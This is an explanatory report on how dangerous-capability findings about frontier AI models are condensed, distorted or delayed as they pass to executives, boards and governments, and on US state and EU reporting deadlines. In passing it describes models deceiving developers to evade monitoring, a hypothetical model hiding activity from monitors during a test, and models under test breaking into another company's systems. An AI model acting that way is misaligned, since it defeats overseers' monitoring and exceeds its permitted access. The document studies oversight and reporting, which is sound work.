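# How the chain of intermediaries shapes responses to dangerous capability findings

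## Who handles a dangerous capability finding, and what passing it on can do to it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. In these structured tests, called evaluations, a tester might ask a model to break into a computer network, find unknown flaws in widely used software, or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A dangerous capability finding is evidence, usually from an evaluation, that a model could help cause serious harm.

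The people who make a finding can seldom do much about it. An evaluation team cannot postpone a product launch, and a chief executive cannot repair a flaw in software that another company maintains. The finding therefore has to reach those who can act on it, and the people and bodies that pass it along form a chain of intermediaries. A handover, in which one intermediary passes the finding to the next, usually shortens it. A test may produce thousands of pages of transcripts, which the team summarizes in a forty-page report. Someone else reduces the report to a page for the chief executive, and a minister may hear two sentences of that in a meeting. Caveats, which state a finding's doubts or limits, are easy to cut along the way because the message still makes sense without them.

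A finding concerns what could happen, while an incident has already happened, as when a criminal robs a bank with a model's help, a thief copies a model, or a model under test gets out onto the internet. AI laws in several American states and in the European Union give such incidents their own legal definitions. A finding usually comes from an artificial setting, so people have to argue from the test to what would happen in the real world. Incidents also tend to leave traces that people outside the company may notice, such as victims, outages or police reports. A finding may exist only in a developer's test records, and if nobody passes it on, nobody outside will know to ask about it.

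### The usual holders

The evaluation team gets the finding first. Its members know exactly what the model did and can run the test again, but they have little say over anything else. Their safety lead can compare the result with other tests, decide that the model has crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, and recommend holding it back. The chief executive can then decide to delay the release, restrict the company's internal use of the model, spend money on safeguards, or call a government. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive and can demand records that management has not offered.

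Outside the company, an independent evaluator can repeat the test without a stake in the launch date and can compare models from rival developers, which a developer's own staff cannot easily do. A safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) can add secret knowledge about what hostile states and criminals can already do, and can brief the rest of government, but most institutes cannot order a company to do anything. A minister can propose laws, direct agencies, release public money and speak to other governments. Defenders, such as software maintainers, banks, health agencies and anyone else who can reduce the harm once told, can fix the flawed program or watch for the particular fraud, which a minister cannot do. Members of the public, who come last in the chain, can protect themselves, vote, sue or stop buying.

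Real routes skip steps and branch. A developer may bring in an outside evaluator before telling its own board, or tell a software maintainer months before it tells a minister. But the general pattern is still a problem, because the holders who understand the evidence best are near the start of the chain and many of the important powers to act on it are near the end.

### Omission, distortion and delay

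Three things can go wrong at a handover. In an omission, the holder leaves out all or part of the finding. In a distortion, the holder softens the finding, exaggerates it or changes its meaning. In a delay, the finding arrives too late for the receiver to use it well.

An invented example shows each of them. Suppose an evaluation team writes: "In 6 of 20 attempts the model took control of a simulated company network without human help. Nobody was guarding the network. We stopped after 20 attempts for lack of time, and a more patient attacker might do better."

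The safety lead, short of space, keeps the opening sentence and drops the rest. The effect of this omission on the chief executive is hard to predict, because losing the remark about guards makes the result look too alarming, while losing the remark about patience makes it look too mild. Leaving the whole result out of the launch briefing would be a more serious omission.

An intermediary might distort "6 of 20 attempts" on an unguarded simulation into "the model can take over company networks" or, equally, into "the model had some success on toy problems". Both phrases are defensible descriptions of the test, but they would give readers different pictures of the model.

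Delay can limit the response to a finding even when the message is accurate. Suppose every word reaches the chief executive intact, but nine days after customers gained access to the model. The least disruptive response, holding the release, is no longer possible. Preventing distortion can also add to the delay, since the obvious way to do it is to have someone check the message before it goes up the chain, and checking takes time.

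### How losses multiply

The economist Oliver Williamson gave the simplest model of loss in a hierarchy in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). To explain why firms do not grow without limit, he argued that each layer of management carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intends, and that these fractions multiply as layers are added. Losses multiply in the same way when reports pass up through the layers.

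If each handover keeps a given caveat with probability *p*, independently of the others, the caveat survives *n* handovers with probability *pⁿ*. Even if *p* is 0.9, a caveat survives five handovers with probability 0.59. A finding that passed through all nine holders above in turn would undergo eight handovers, which lowers the probability to 0.43. With three separate caveats and five handovers, all three survive only about one time in five.

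A second chain makes the caveat more likely to reach the receiver. If the same finding also travels by a separate route of five handovers, with the same chances and no connection to the first, the probability that both routes lose the caveat is 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17. The caveat therefore reaches the receiver at least once with probability 0.83, compared with 0.59 for a single route.

These numbers are illustrations, and the assumptions behind them fail in ways that matter:

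- Handovers are not equally reliable. If four of the five keep the caveat with probability 0.98 and one keeps it half the time, it survives with probability 0.46. Improving the four good handovers would achieve almost nothing.
- Survival at one step is not independent of survival at the next. A short, striking caveat tends to get through everywhere, and a technical one tends to die early. Suppose half of all caveats always survive and the other half survive each handover with probability 0.8. The average per handover at the outset is still 0.9, but the share that survives five handovers rises to 0.66.
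- Two chains are rarely independent, because they usually start from the same team's report. If they share their first handover and separate after it, the chance of at least one delivery falls from 0.83 to 0.79. If they share the first three, it falls to 0.70.
- A lost caveat need not stay lost. A board member can ask how the test worked.

A reply to Williamson by Guillermo Calvo and a co-author bears on that last possibility. They showed that loss of control need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, but may limit it if they can. They studied effort at work rather than reporting, but their result suggests that a chief executive who occasionally reads the original test record without notice may improve all the summaries, not only the one being checked.

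A caveat can also be delivered without being believed. A minister who receives one briefing with the caveat and another without it has to decide which to trust, and the multiplication doesn't help with that decision.

### Conclusions that arrive without their evidence

Much of the loss of caveats is part of an intermediary's job, rather than a kind of accident as in Williamson's arithmetic. In *Organizations*, a founding text of organisation theory, March and Simon (1958) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The receiver then cannot check the reasoning and can only decide how far to trust the person who did it.

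In the invented example, the safety lead might send up "cyber risk: high, safeguards adequate". Even if that judgement is excellent, the chief executive cannot learn from it about the 20 attempts or the missing guards, or tell how long people argued before settling on "adequate". If the board later hears that "management considers the risk acceptable", it receives management's conclusion about the safety lead's conclusion.

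Every large organisation needs intermediaries to condense findings. Ministers cannot read transcripts of intrusion tests, and a safety lead who forwarded everything would be of little use. But influence moves to whoever does the condensing. A chief executive who receives one rating with no reasons still formally makes the decision, but the person who chose the rating has made most of it. In the loss model, *p* for a caveat may be close to 0.9 at most handovers and close to zero at the one where a report becomes a rating.

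People may also withhold a finding because they are reluctant to pass on bad news. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described this reluctance and called it the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted an experiment that would isolate the badness of the news from everything else that might make a messenger hesitate: the recipient's earlier behaviour, the relationship between the two, the messenger's connection with the message, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it.

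Later experiments found the same reluctance even between strangers and in text messages and email. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers deliberately "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders forwarded more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, compared good and bad news across face-to-face talk, text messages and email. People were more reluctant to share bad news whichever channel the recipient had used to contact them, and their reluctance seemed to come more from a private fear of distressing the recipient than from worry about appearances.

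None of these people had a career at stake. An engineer who tells a chief executive, a week before a launch, that the model can take over networks is giving bad news to someone who controls the engineer's pay, so the laboratory effect probably understates the pressure inside a company. The effect may be a poor guide to later steps in the chain, because a safety institute that reports a hazard to a minister is doing its job, and the hazard is not the minister's fault.

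### Reports from people with a stake in the answer

A messenger may also slant a report on purpose to get a particular response. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the receiver knows about this motive, the sender ends up reporting only a broad category into which the truth falls. The categories can be finer when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer.

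In the standard example, a finding has a true severity between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. Only the sender knows the severity. The receiver wants a response that matches it exactly, while the sender wants one that is weaker by a fixed amount *b*, the sender's bias, perhaps because a strong response would delay a product. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it prefers. Sending a message adds nothing to either side's loss, and the receiver cannot check whether the message is true.

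Exact reports cannot work here. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would report a severity *b* below the truth. The receiver would learn to add *b* back, the sender would understate by more, and the numbers would become meaningless. Categories can work, provided that a sender whose finding lies exactly on the border between two of them is indifferent between them. The receiver responds to each category as if the severity were at its midpoint. The borderline sender is therefore indifferent when the two midpoints are equally far from the response it wants, which requires the milder category to be 4*b* wider than the more severe one.

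With *N* categories, the narrowest of width *w*, the widths are therefore *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on. Their sum, *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, must equal 1. Since *w* must be greater than zero, the maximum number of distinct messages the sender can convey is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. Dean (2017) derives the same limit, in slightly different symbols, in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*.

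The value must be below 1. For a bias of 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the sender can use at most three. For a bias of 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, so the sender can use only one. The sender then says the same thing whatever the truth is, and the receiver learns nothing.

The three categories differ in width. "Severe" covers 0.87 to 1, "moderate" covers 0.53 to 0.87, and "mild" covers everything below 0.53. A sender who wants a weak response is therefore precise and believable when admitting to a severe finding, but the reassuring message, "mild", covers more than half the scale. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the matching intuition that a sender with the opposite bias can credibly admit to the lowest possible value. So someone who gains from alarm, such as a firm that sells defences, is most believable when calling a finding minor.

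Wolitzky notes that in this version of the model, both the sender and the receiver prefer outcomes that carry more information. With three categories, the receiver's typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.13, compared with 0.29 with no information. The sender bears the same loss from imprecision, plus a fixed loss from the bias. The sender cannot avoid the loss from imprecision by promising honesty, because the receiver has no reason to believe the promise.

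The model assumes that nobody can verify a message, so it applies only partly to AI findings. Wolitzky contrasts it with models of hard evidence, where what a sender can say depends on the truth. Test results lie somewhere between the two. A transcript of a successful intrusion is hard evidence, and another team can run the attack again. "We looked carefully and found nothing" is much closer to an unverifiable message, since the receiver seldom knows how carefully anyone looked. People are also somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed in laboratory tests that less information gets through as interests diverge, but senders consistently revealed more than their interests called for.

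### When an intermediary helps

In mathematical models, adding an intermediary with its own interests does not necessarily make matters worse. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a line of intermediaries, each of whom wants to influence the final decision.

They began with pure strategies, in which each intermediary always treats a given message the same way. The pessimistic view is right in this case. Intermediaries cannot improve on direct communication, a more biased intermediary can only shrink the set of possible outcomes, and their order makes no difference. A distinction gets through only if every person in the line would rather relay it than change it, so one strongly biased deputy can block it from any position.

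The results change with mixed strategies, in which an intermediary sometimes relays a message and sometimes alters it, with probabilities the others can anticipate. The following example uses formulas from *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011). Suppose a developer wants a response 0.3 weaker than the truth warrants. This exceeds the limit of 0.25, so direct reports convey nothing and the receiver always responds at 0.5. Now suppose the developer reports through a slightly cautious outside evaluator, who wants a response 0.1 stronger than the truth warrants. The developer reports "high" when severity is above 0.8 and "low" otherwise. The evaluator passes on every "high" but changes "low" to "high" three times in eight. The receiver, who knows this, responds at 0.6 to "high" and at 0.4 to "low".

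Some information now reaches the receiver, where none did before. Because the evaluator's habit makes "high" a weaker signal, a developer with a severe finding no longer fears that admitting it will bring a response near 0.9, and so admits it. This reduces the receiver's typical error only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27. The appendix shows, for a case with two messages, that slight uncertainty about how biased the intermediary is produces nearly the same behaviour without the evaluator having to randomise.

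*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the underlying idea to an earlier example by the game theorist Roger Myerson. In it, a sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two possible situations, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt softens the receiver's reaction, making communication possible where a reliable messenger would have made it impossible. Blume and colleagues proved that, in the standard worked case, a little noise can make both parties better off for almost every level of bias.

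Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved the strongest result in favour of intermediaries. However large the gap between an expert's and a decision-maker's interests, some self-interested mediator would serve the decision-maker as well as the best possible neutral one. But the mediator's leaning has to suit that gap, and organisations do not choose their deputies by calculating which leaning would. According to *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction*, a mediator who shares the expert's leaning can still help, but only if direct talk already conveyed some information. In the worked case above, the developer's own reports carry no information, so an evaluator who also wants a weak response cannot help.

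All of this depends on a receiver who knows everyone's bias and reasons perfectly about it. A minister who takes "high" at face value gets only the garbling. The appendix has a more usable result about two intermediaries working in parallel. In its example, the sender wants a response 0.1 stronger than the receiver does, and the two intermediaries each want one 0.8 stronger than the receiver does. Either intermediary alone would always report the higher of the sender's two messages, so the receiver could not tell which one was sent. But if the sender tells both at once and they report separately, honest relaying becomes stable. The receiver can treat any disagreement between them as a sign that the true value is 0 and respond accordingly, which is the response both intermediaries least want. So besides giving a caveat another chance to survive, a second chain can make each messenger more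 careful, as long as the two cannot coordinate their reports and the receiver does react when the reports differ.

### Alarm that grows while facts disappear

Experiments with real people show that information about a hazard can also be distorted without bad faith as it is passed on. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) gave the first person in each chain a balanced overview of a chemical and its risks. As the information passed from person to person, its content gradually disappeared, but the sense of danger spread and grew. Gaissmaier, in *How Does Risk Perception Change over the Course of Communication Chains*, adds that the make-up of the group affected people's final attitudes.

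Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran a larger experiment that also tested a remedy. They recruited 154 people, most in their early twenties, for 14 chains. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy, which people dread, and seven discussed food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in total, balanced between dangers and advantages, and wrote a message for the next person. The second to fifth people each read only the previous message and wrote a new one. To test the remedy, the researchers split each chain into two branches at the sixth position, and the sixth person on one branch read the original articles as well as the latest message, while the sixth person on the other read only the message. Both branches continued to the eighth position.

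At each handover, 37% of the statements in the nuclear chains and 35% in the food chains were lost. Writers distorted 43% and 46%, respectively, and the chance that a new statement appeared was 45% and 37%. The loss model's survival probability of 0.9 looks high by comparison. A statement that survives each handover with a probability of about 0.64 gets through five of them about one time in ten. The participants were volunteers with no training and no duty to be accurate, so a safety lead should do better, but would have to raise that probability from about 0.64 to 0.9 to match the model.

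The messages also became more negative. Across the nuclear chains, 74% of the positive and negative statements were negative, compared with 65% in the food chains, though both had started from balanced articles. The negative share rose significantly from position to position only in the nuclear chains. People also dread biological weapons and attacks on power grids, so a finding about either could well become more negative in the same way, at least once it reaches people who know little about it.

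This is in tension with the reluctance to pass on bad news, and other experiments complicate it further. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, people in a network could send each other signals of safety or danger when a disaster might or might not be coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false and the danger signals were true. In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals again spread further than true warnings in the first round with a disaster, but less far in later rounds.

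These results may differ because some messengers risk more than others by giving a warning. The volunteers who wrote about nuclear energy had nothing to lose by dwelling on accidents, while a messenger who must upset a superior has more reason to stay quiet. Prior opinion also plays a part. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* summarises earlier work as finding that people tend to pass on what fits their first view of a risk and neglect the rest. The same finding could therefore be played down inside a company that hopes to launch and exaggerated among outsiders who already fear the technology. No experiment has followed one finding through both settings, so this remains a conjecture.

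Jagiello and Hills's remedy, showing people the original articles, was only partly successful. At position six, people who saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, against 61% for those who saw only the message, and they introduced many more new statements. But their messages were not significantly less negative, so sending a frightened minister the full test report afterwards may not calm them. Prior knowledge made more difference to tone. Across all the chains, people who already knew more about the subject wrote less negative messages, and their own sense of the risk rose less, although for nuclear energy alone the link between knowledge and what people wrote was not statistically significant.

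## Who must be told, and how soon

Reporting laws can take some discretion away from an intermediary who would rather not pass on bad news by setting a reporting clock, a deadline that runs from a defined event. As of December 2026, most of the clocks that apply to frontier developers start when a company releases a model or when a model causes harm. A test result about an unreleased model that has caused no harm usually does not start a clock. The main exceptions are the American state rules on internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model, and some of the European Union's rules for the most powerful models.

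### Promises without dates, and a federal duty that ended

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test models before release for dangers such as biological and cyber threats, and to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" with each other and with governments. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new public release, including its safety evaluations, except where publication would be irresponsible. They set no deadline for sharing information about dangerous capabilities and did not specify which official should receive it.

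Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain publicly how it was meeting the commitments. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justified. They were still supposed to share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate", which let each company decide when to do so.

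For almost fifteen months, the United States also had a binding duty that covered test results directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the largest models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the government powers over industry. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include the results of any tests a company had run on certain dangers, such as whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain or could find and exploit software flaws. Companies had to report these results even if no one had been harmed and the model had not been released. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reporting quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final.

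The US federal government now relies on agreements with individual developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and in May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests unreleased models with developers' consent, and the British government has signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

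These agreements mainly cover access to models, and their public descriptions mention no deadline for a developer to report what its own tests found. With access to the model, the institute's staff may find the hazard themselves, which avoids several steps in the reporting chain and gives them the original evidence. But they may not learn of it in time if the developer provides the model late or provides a different version.

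### Three state laws, one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

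All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and all three require those companies to report a "critical safety incident". The definition, which is the same in each, covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
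- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A test showing that a model can give such help is therefore strong evidence of a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. But the duty to report applies to incidents, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena,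 2026) points out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm.

California's legislators chose this limit late in the bill's passage. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, confining some categories of incident to those that result in harm and folding a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". In the Act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature still justifies prompt reporting partly as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But a capability can emerge in a test months before it hurts anyone, and the Act's definition of an incident leaves out most such cases.

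The fourth kind of incident, deception, is the only one that can occur without harm, and it is excluded when it happens in a test. A developer may have to report a model that hides what it is doing from the developer's monitors during ordinary work, but need not report one that does so in an evaluation designed to find out whether it would. The exclusion protects companies from having to report every time their own testers get a model to deceive them, but those results include some of the most informative findings.

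### When the state clocks start

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, and the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed also sets a 72-hour deadline, with reports going to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

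All three laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The 24-hour limit also applies only to critical safety incidents, so a frightening test result does not become reportable within 24 hours just because someone at the company believes danger is close.

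CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with the graded deadlines in California and the EU, but the final New York law is also graded, since it includes the 24-hour limit. A summary can also omit the event that starts a deadline. The synopsis of the California committee's analysis says 15 days "of the incident", while the bill counts from the incident's discovery. Under the synopsis's wording, a company that discovered a theft a month later would already have missed the deadline.

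The choice of starting event also matters inside a company. Suppose an engineer sees a model deceive its monitors on a Monday, the safety lead agrees on Friday that it was deception, and the lawyers conclude two weeks later that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's word "discovering" could arguably refer to any of these dates. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test. This test makes it harder to gain time by putting off a formal decision. But none of the three definition sections specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, so there could still be a dispute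 over whether the deadline runs from the engineer's observation or the lawyers' conclusion.

California's deadlines appear not to have changed in 2026. The codified section, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, has the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines as the Act of September 2025. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. Wolffe (2026) reported on 2 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, that Newsom was planning an executive order to speed up the implementation of new AI laws before the legislature had passed them. New York, by contrast, replaced the whole of its original RAISE Act in 2026 with the version that takes effect in January.

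### What a state report contains, and who reads it

An incident report can be very short. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York's and Illinois's forms must cover the same four things, although the Illinois bill's own list of what a developer must disclose omits internal use. None of the laws requires transcripts, the number of attempts, or a statement of what the developer does not know. A company can therefore comply while passing on a conclusion without its evidence, a practice March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

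This fits the philosophy of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes that philosophy as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. But an official can verify little from a date and a paragraph. The paper lists giving the government sufficient information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

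The reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York and Illinois also let officials decide whether to pass reports on. The public will see only anonymised totals, in annual reports that begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

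The laws also cover the possibility that the federal government sets its own rules. If California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal reporting standard as equivalent, a developer can choose to follow that standard instead, even if it doesn't require a report to the state. New York would require the developer to send the state's office a copy of each federal report at the same time, so the state would still receive reports directly.

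### The summaries of internal use

One duty in the state laws applies even when no incident has occurred, and it is the best evidence that a finding alone can oblige someone to report it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a "large" frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. In California, an evaluation team's discovery that an unreleased model can help with a weapon could reach the Office of Emergency Services this way.

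Whether it does depends on several of the company's choices. The duty covers risk "resulting from internal use", and a company might reason that its own staff are vetted and few, so help with a weapon matters mainly after release. It could then leave the finding out of the summary, or reduce it to a line saying that the internal risk is low. No list of required contents prevents this. The company must also have made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty that applies only when an assessment exists, and sets no minimum standard for one, rewards a company for assessing less.

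Laws in California and New York partly limit that incentive. Large developers there must publish and follow a framework that includes how they assess and manage the risks of internal use. A company that promised regular assessments and then skipped an awkward one would be breaking the law. A promise in its framework to tell the government whenever a model crossed a danger threshold would also be binding. The engrossed Illinois bill delays the framework requirement until 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

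The three states also differ over the timetable and who may read the summaries. In California the developer can set a different schedule by informing the state in writing, whereas in New York the office must agree to it. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. In California and Illinois, the forwarding provisions mention incident reports but not these summaries, and officials must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the summaries are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and the federal government is better placed than a state to act on it. A well-written summary could stay with a state disaster agency that lacks both the expertise to judge it and clear permission to send it on.

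A developer can also start using a model internally and announce it weeks later, all between two quarterly summaries. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training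 ends.

This notice gives the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, an early warning that no American state receives. But it only has to show that the model meets the condition, which for a large model means an estimate of computing power, so the AI Office can learn that a powerful model is coming without learning anything about weapons. The Commission publishes a list of these models, but confidentiality rules protect the information behind it.

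Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act itself sets no number of days. Those are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply, and they run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

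- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

A signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved, and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause must follow. The American forms require far less. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so its only deadline is the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, left Articles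 52 and 55 unchanged.

Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. It must include evaluation results and random samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs, so the AI Office receives some original evidence as well as conclusions. Of all the current duties, this one would give a government the most usable account of a dangerous capability finding. But the report isn't due until the company places the model on the market, and if the AI Office agrees, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later.

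It is uncertain how far the EU duties apply before that point. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although the Article 52 notice is plainly meant to cover models still in training. The question arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws clearly covered the incident, while Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the EU Act covered it but may not cover future incidents.

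### A finding on day 0

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027, when all three state laws are in effect, a developer's evaluation team finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Nobody is hurt, nobody has stolen the model, and it has not deceived anyone. The company has revenue above $500 million, has signed the EU Code and has agreements with CAISI and AISI. Staff already use the model. Day 15 is 19 January and day 90 is 4 April.

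| Regime | Must know by day 1 | Must know by day 15 | Must know by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul commitments | No one | No one | No one by a fixed date |
| CAISI and AISI agreements | No one | No one by a published deadline | No one by a published deadline |
| California SB 53 | No one | No one, unless a summary happens to fall due | Office of Emergency Services, if an internal-use assessment covers the finding and its summary is due |
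| New York RAISE Act | No one | No one | Office in the Department of Financial Services, on the same conditions |
| Illinois SB 315 | No one | No one | Emergency management agency, on the same conditions |
| EU AI Act and Code | No one | AI Office, but only that the model meets the systemic-risk threshold | AI Office, if the model is on the market by then |

In the European row, the AI Office probably knew about the model before day 0, because the developer could foresee how much computing power training would use. The two-week limit matters here only if the developer passed the threshold unexpectedly.

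The state entries for day 90 are uncertain because they depend on when the developer's reporting cycle starts. If a three-month cycle starts on 1 January, the developer's summaries are due around 1 April, which is day 87. A California company on a different cycle might have to file a summary on day 2, before anyone has finished assessing the new result, and not have to file the next until day 92. Under Executive Order 14110, by contrast, the finding would have belonged in a report to the Commerce Department as a test result, whatever the company thought about its internal risk.

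Small changes to the facts produce very different timetables. Suppose a thief copies the weights on day 20 and the company discovers this the same day. Under the Code, the company should tell the AI Office by day 25, if the rules apply to a model it has never marketed. The state laws would still require no incident report, because the theft has not yet killed or injured anyone, even though a criminal now has a model that can help with a biological weapon.

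Or suppose that during the weapons test on day 0 the model also concealed its activity from the company's monitors. The team designed the test to measure knowledge of biology, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests would probably not apply. If the company accepted at once that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, it would have to report it to New York and Illinois by day 3 and to California by day 15, and the states would learn about the weapon as a result.

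A release changes the timetable most. If the company releases the model on day 30, California requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by that day, with redactions for public safety or trade secrets. The European Model Report is also due then. The public could then read about the hazard two months before the Office of Emergency Services received its confidential summary. If the company decides the finding is too serious to release the model, neither document is due. Withholding the model may well be the safest response, but it removes the two duties most likely to reveal the finding.

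## What company boards are told, from OpenAI in 2022 to the delayed models of 2026

Under the reporting laws, companies report to government agencies and mostly decide for themselves what their own directors learn. A board can dismiss the chief executive, but directors are usually part-time and depend on the chief executive's staff for information. OpenAI's board is the best documented among AI developers. Its directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in November 2023, and former directors and staff later testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against the company.

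### OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned about it on Twitter. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that the company did not respond to Fortune's questions about her account. Toner repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026. The Daily Journal reports that she presented it as part of a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Lopatto (2026) writes in The Verge that Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

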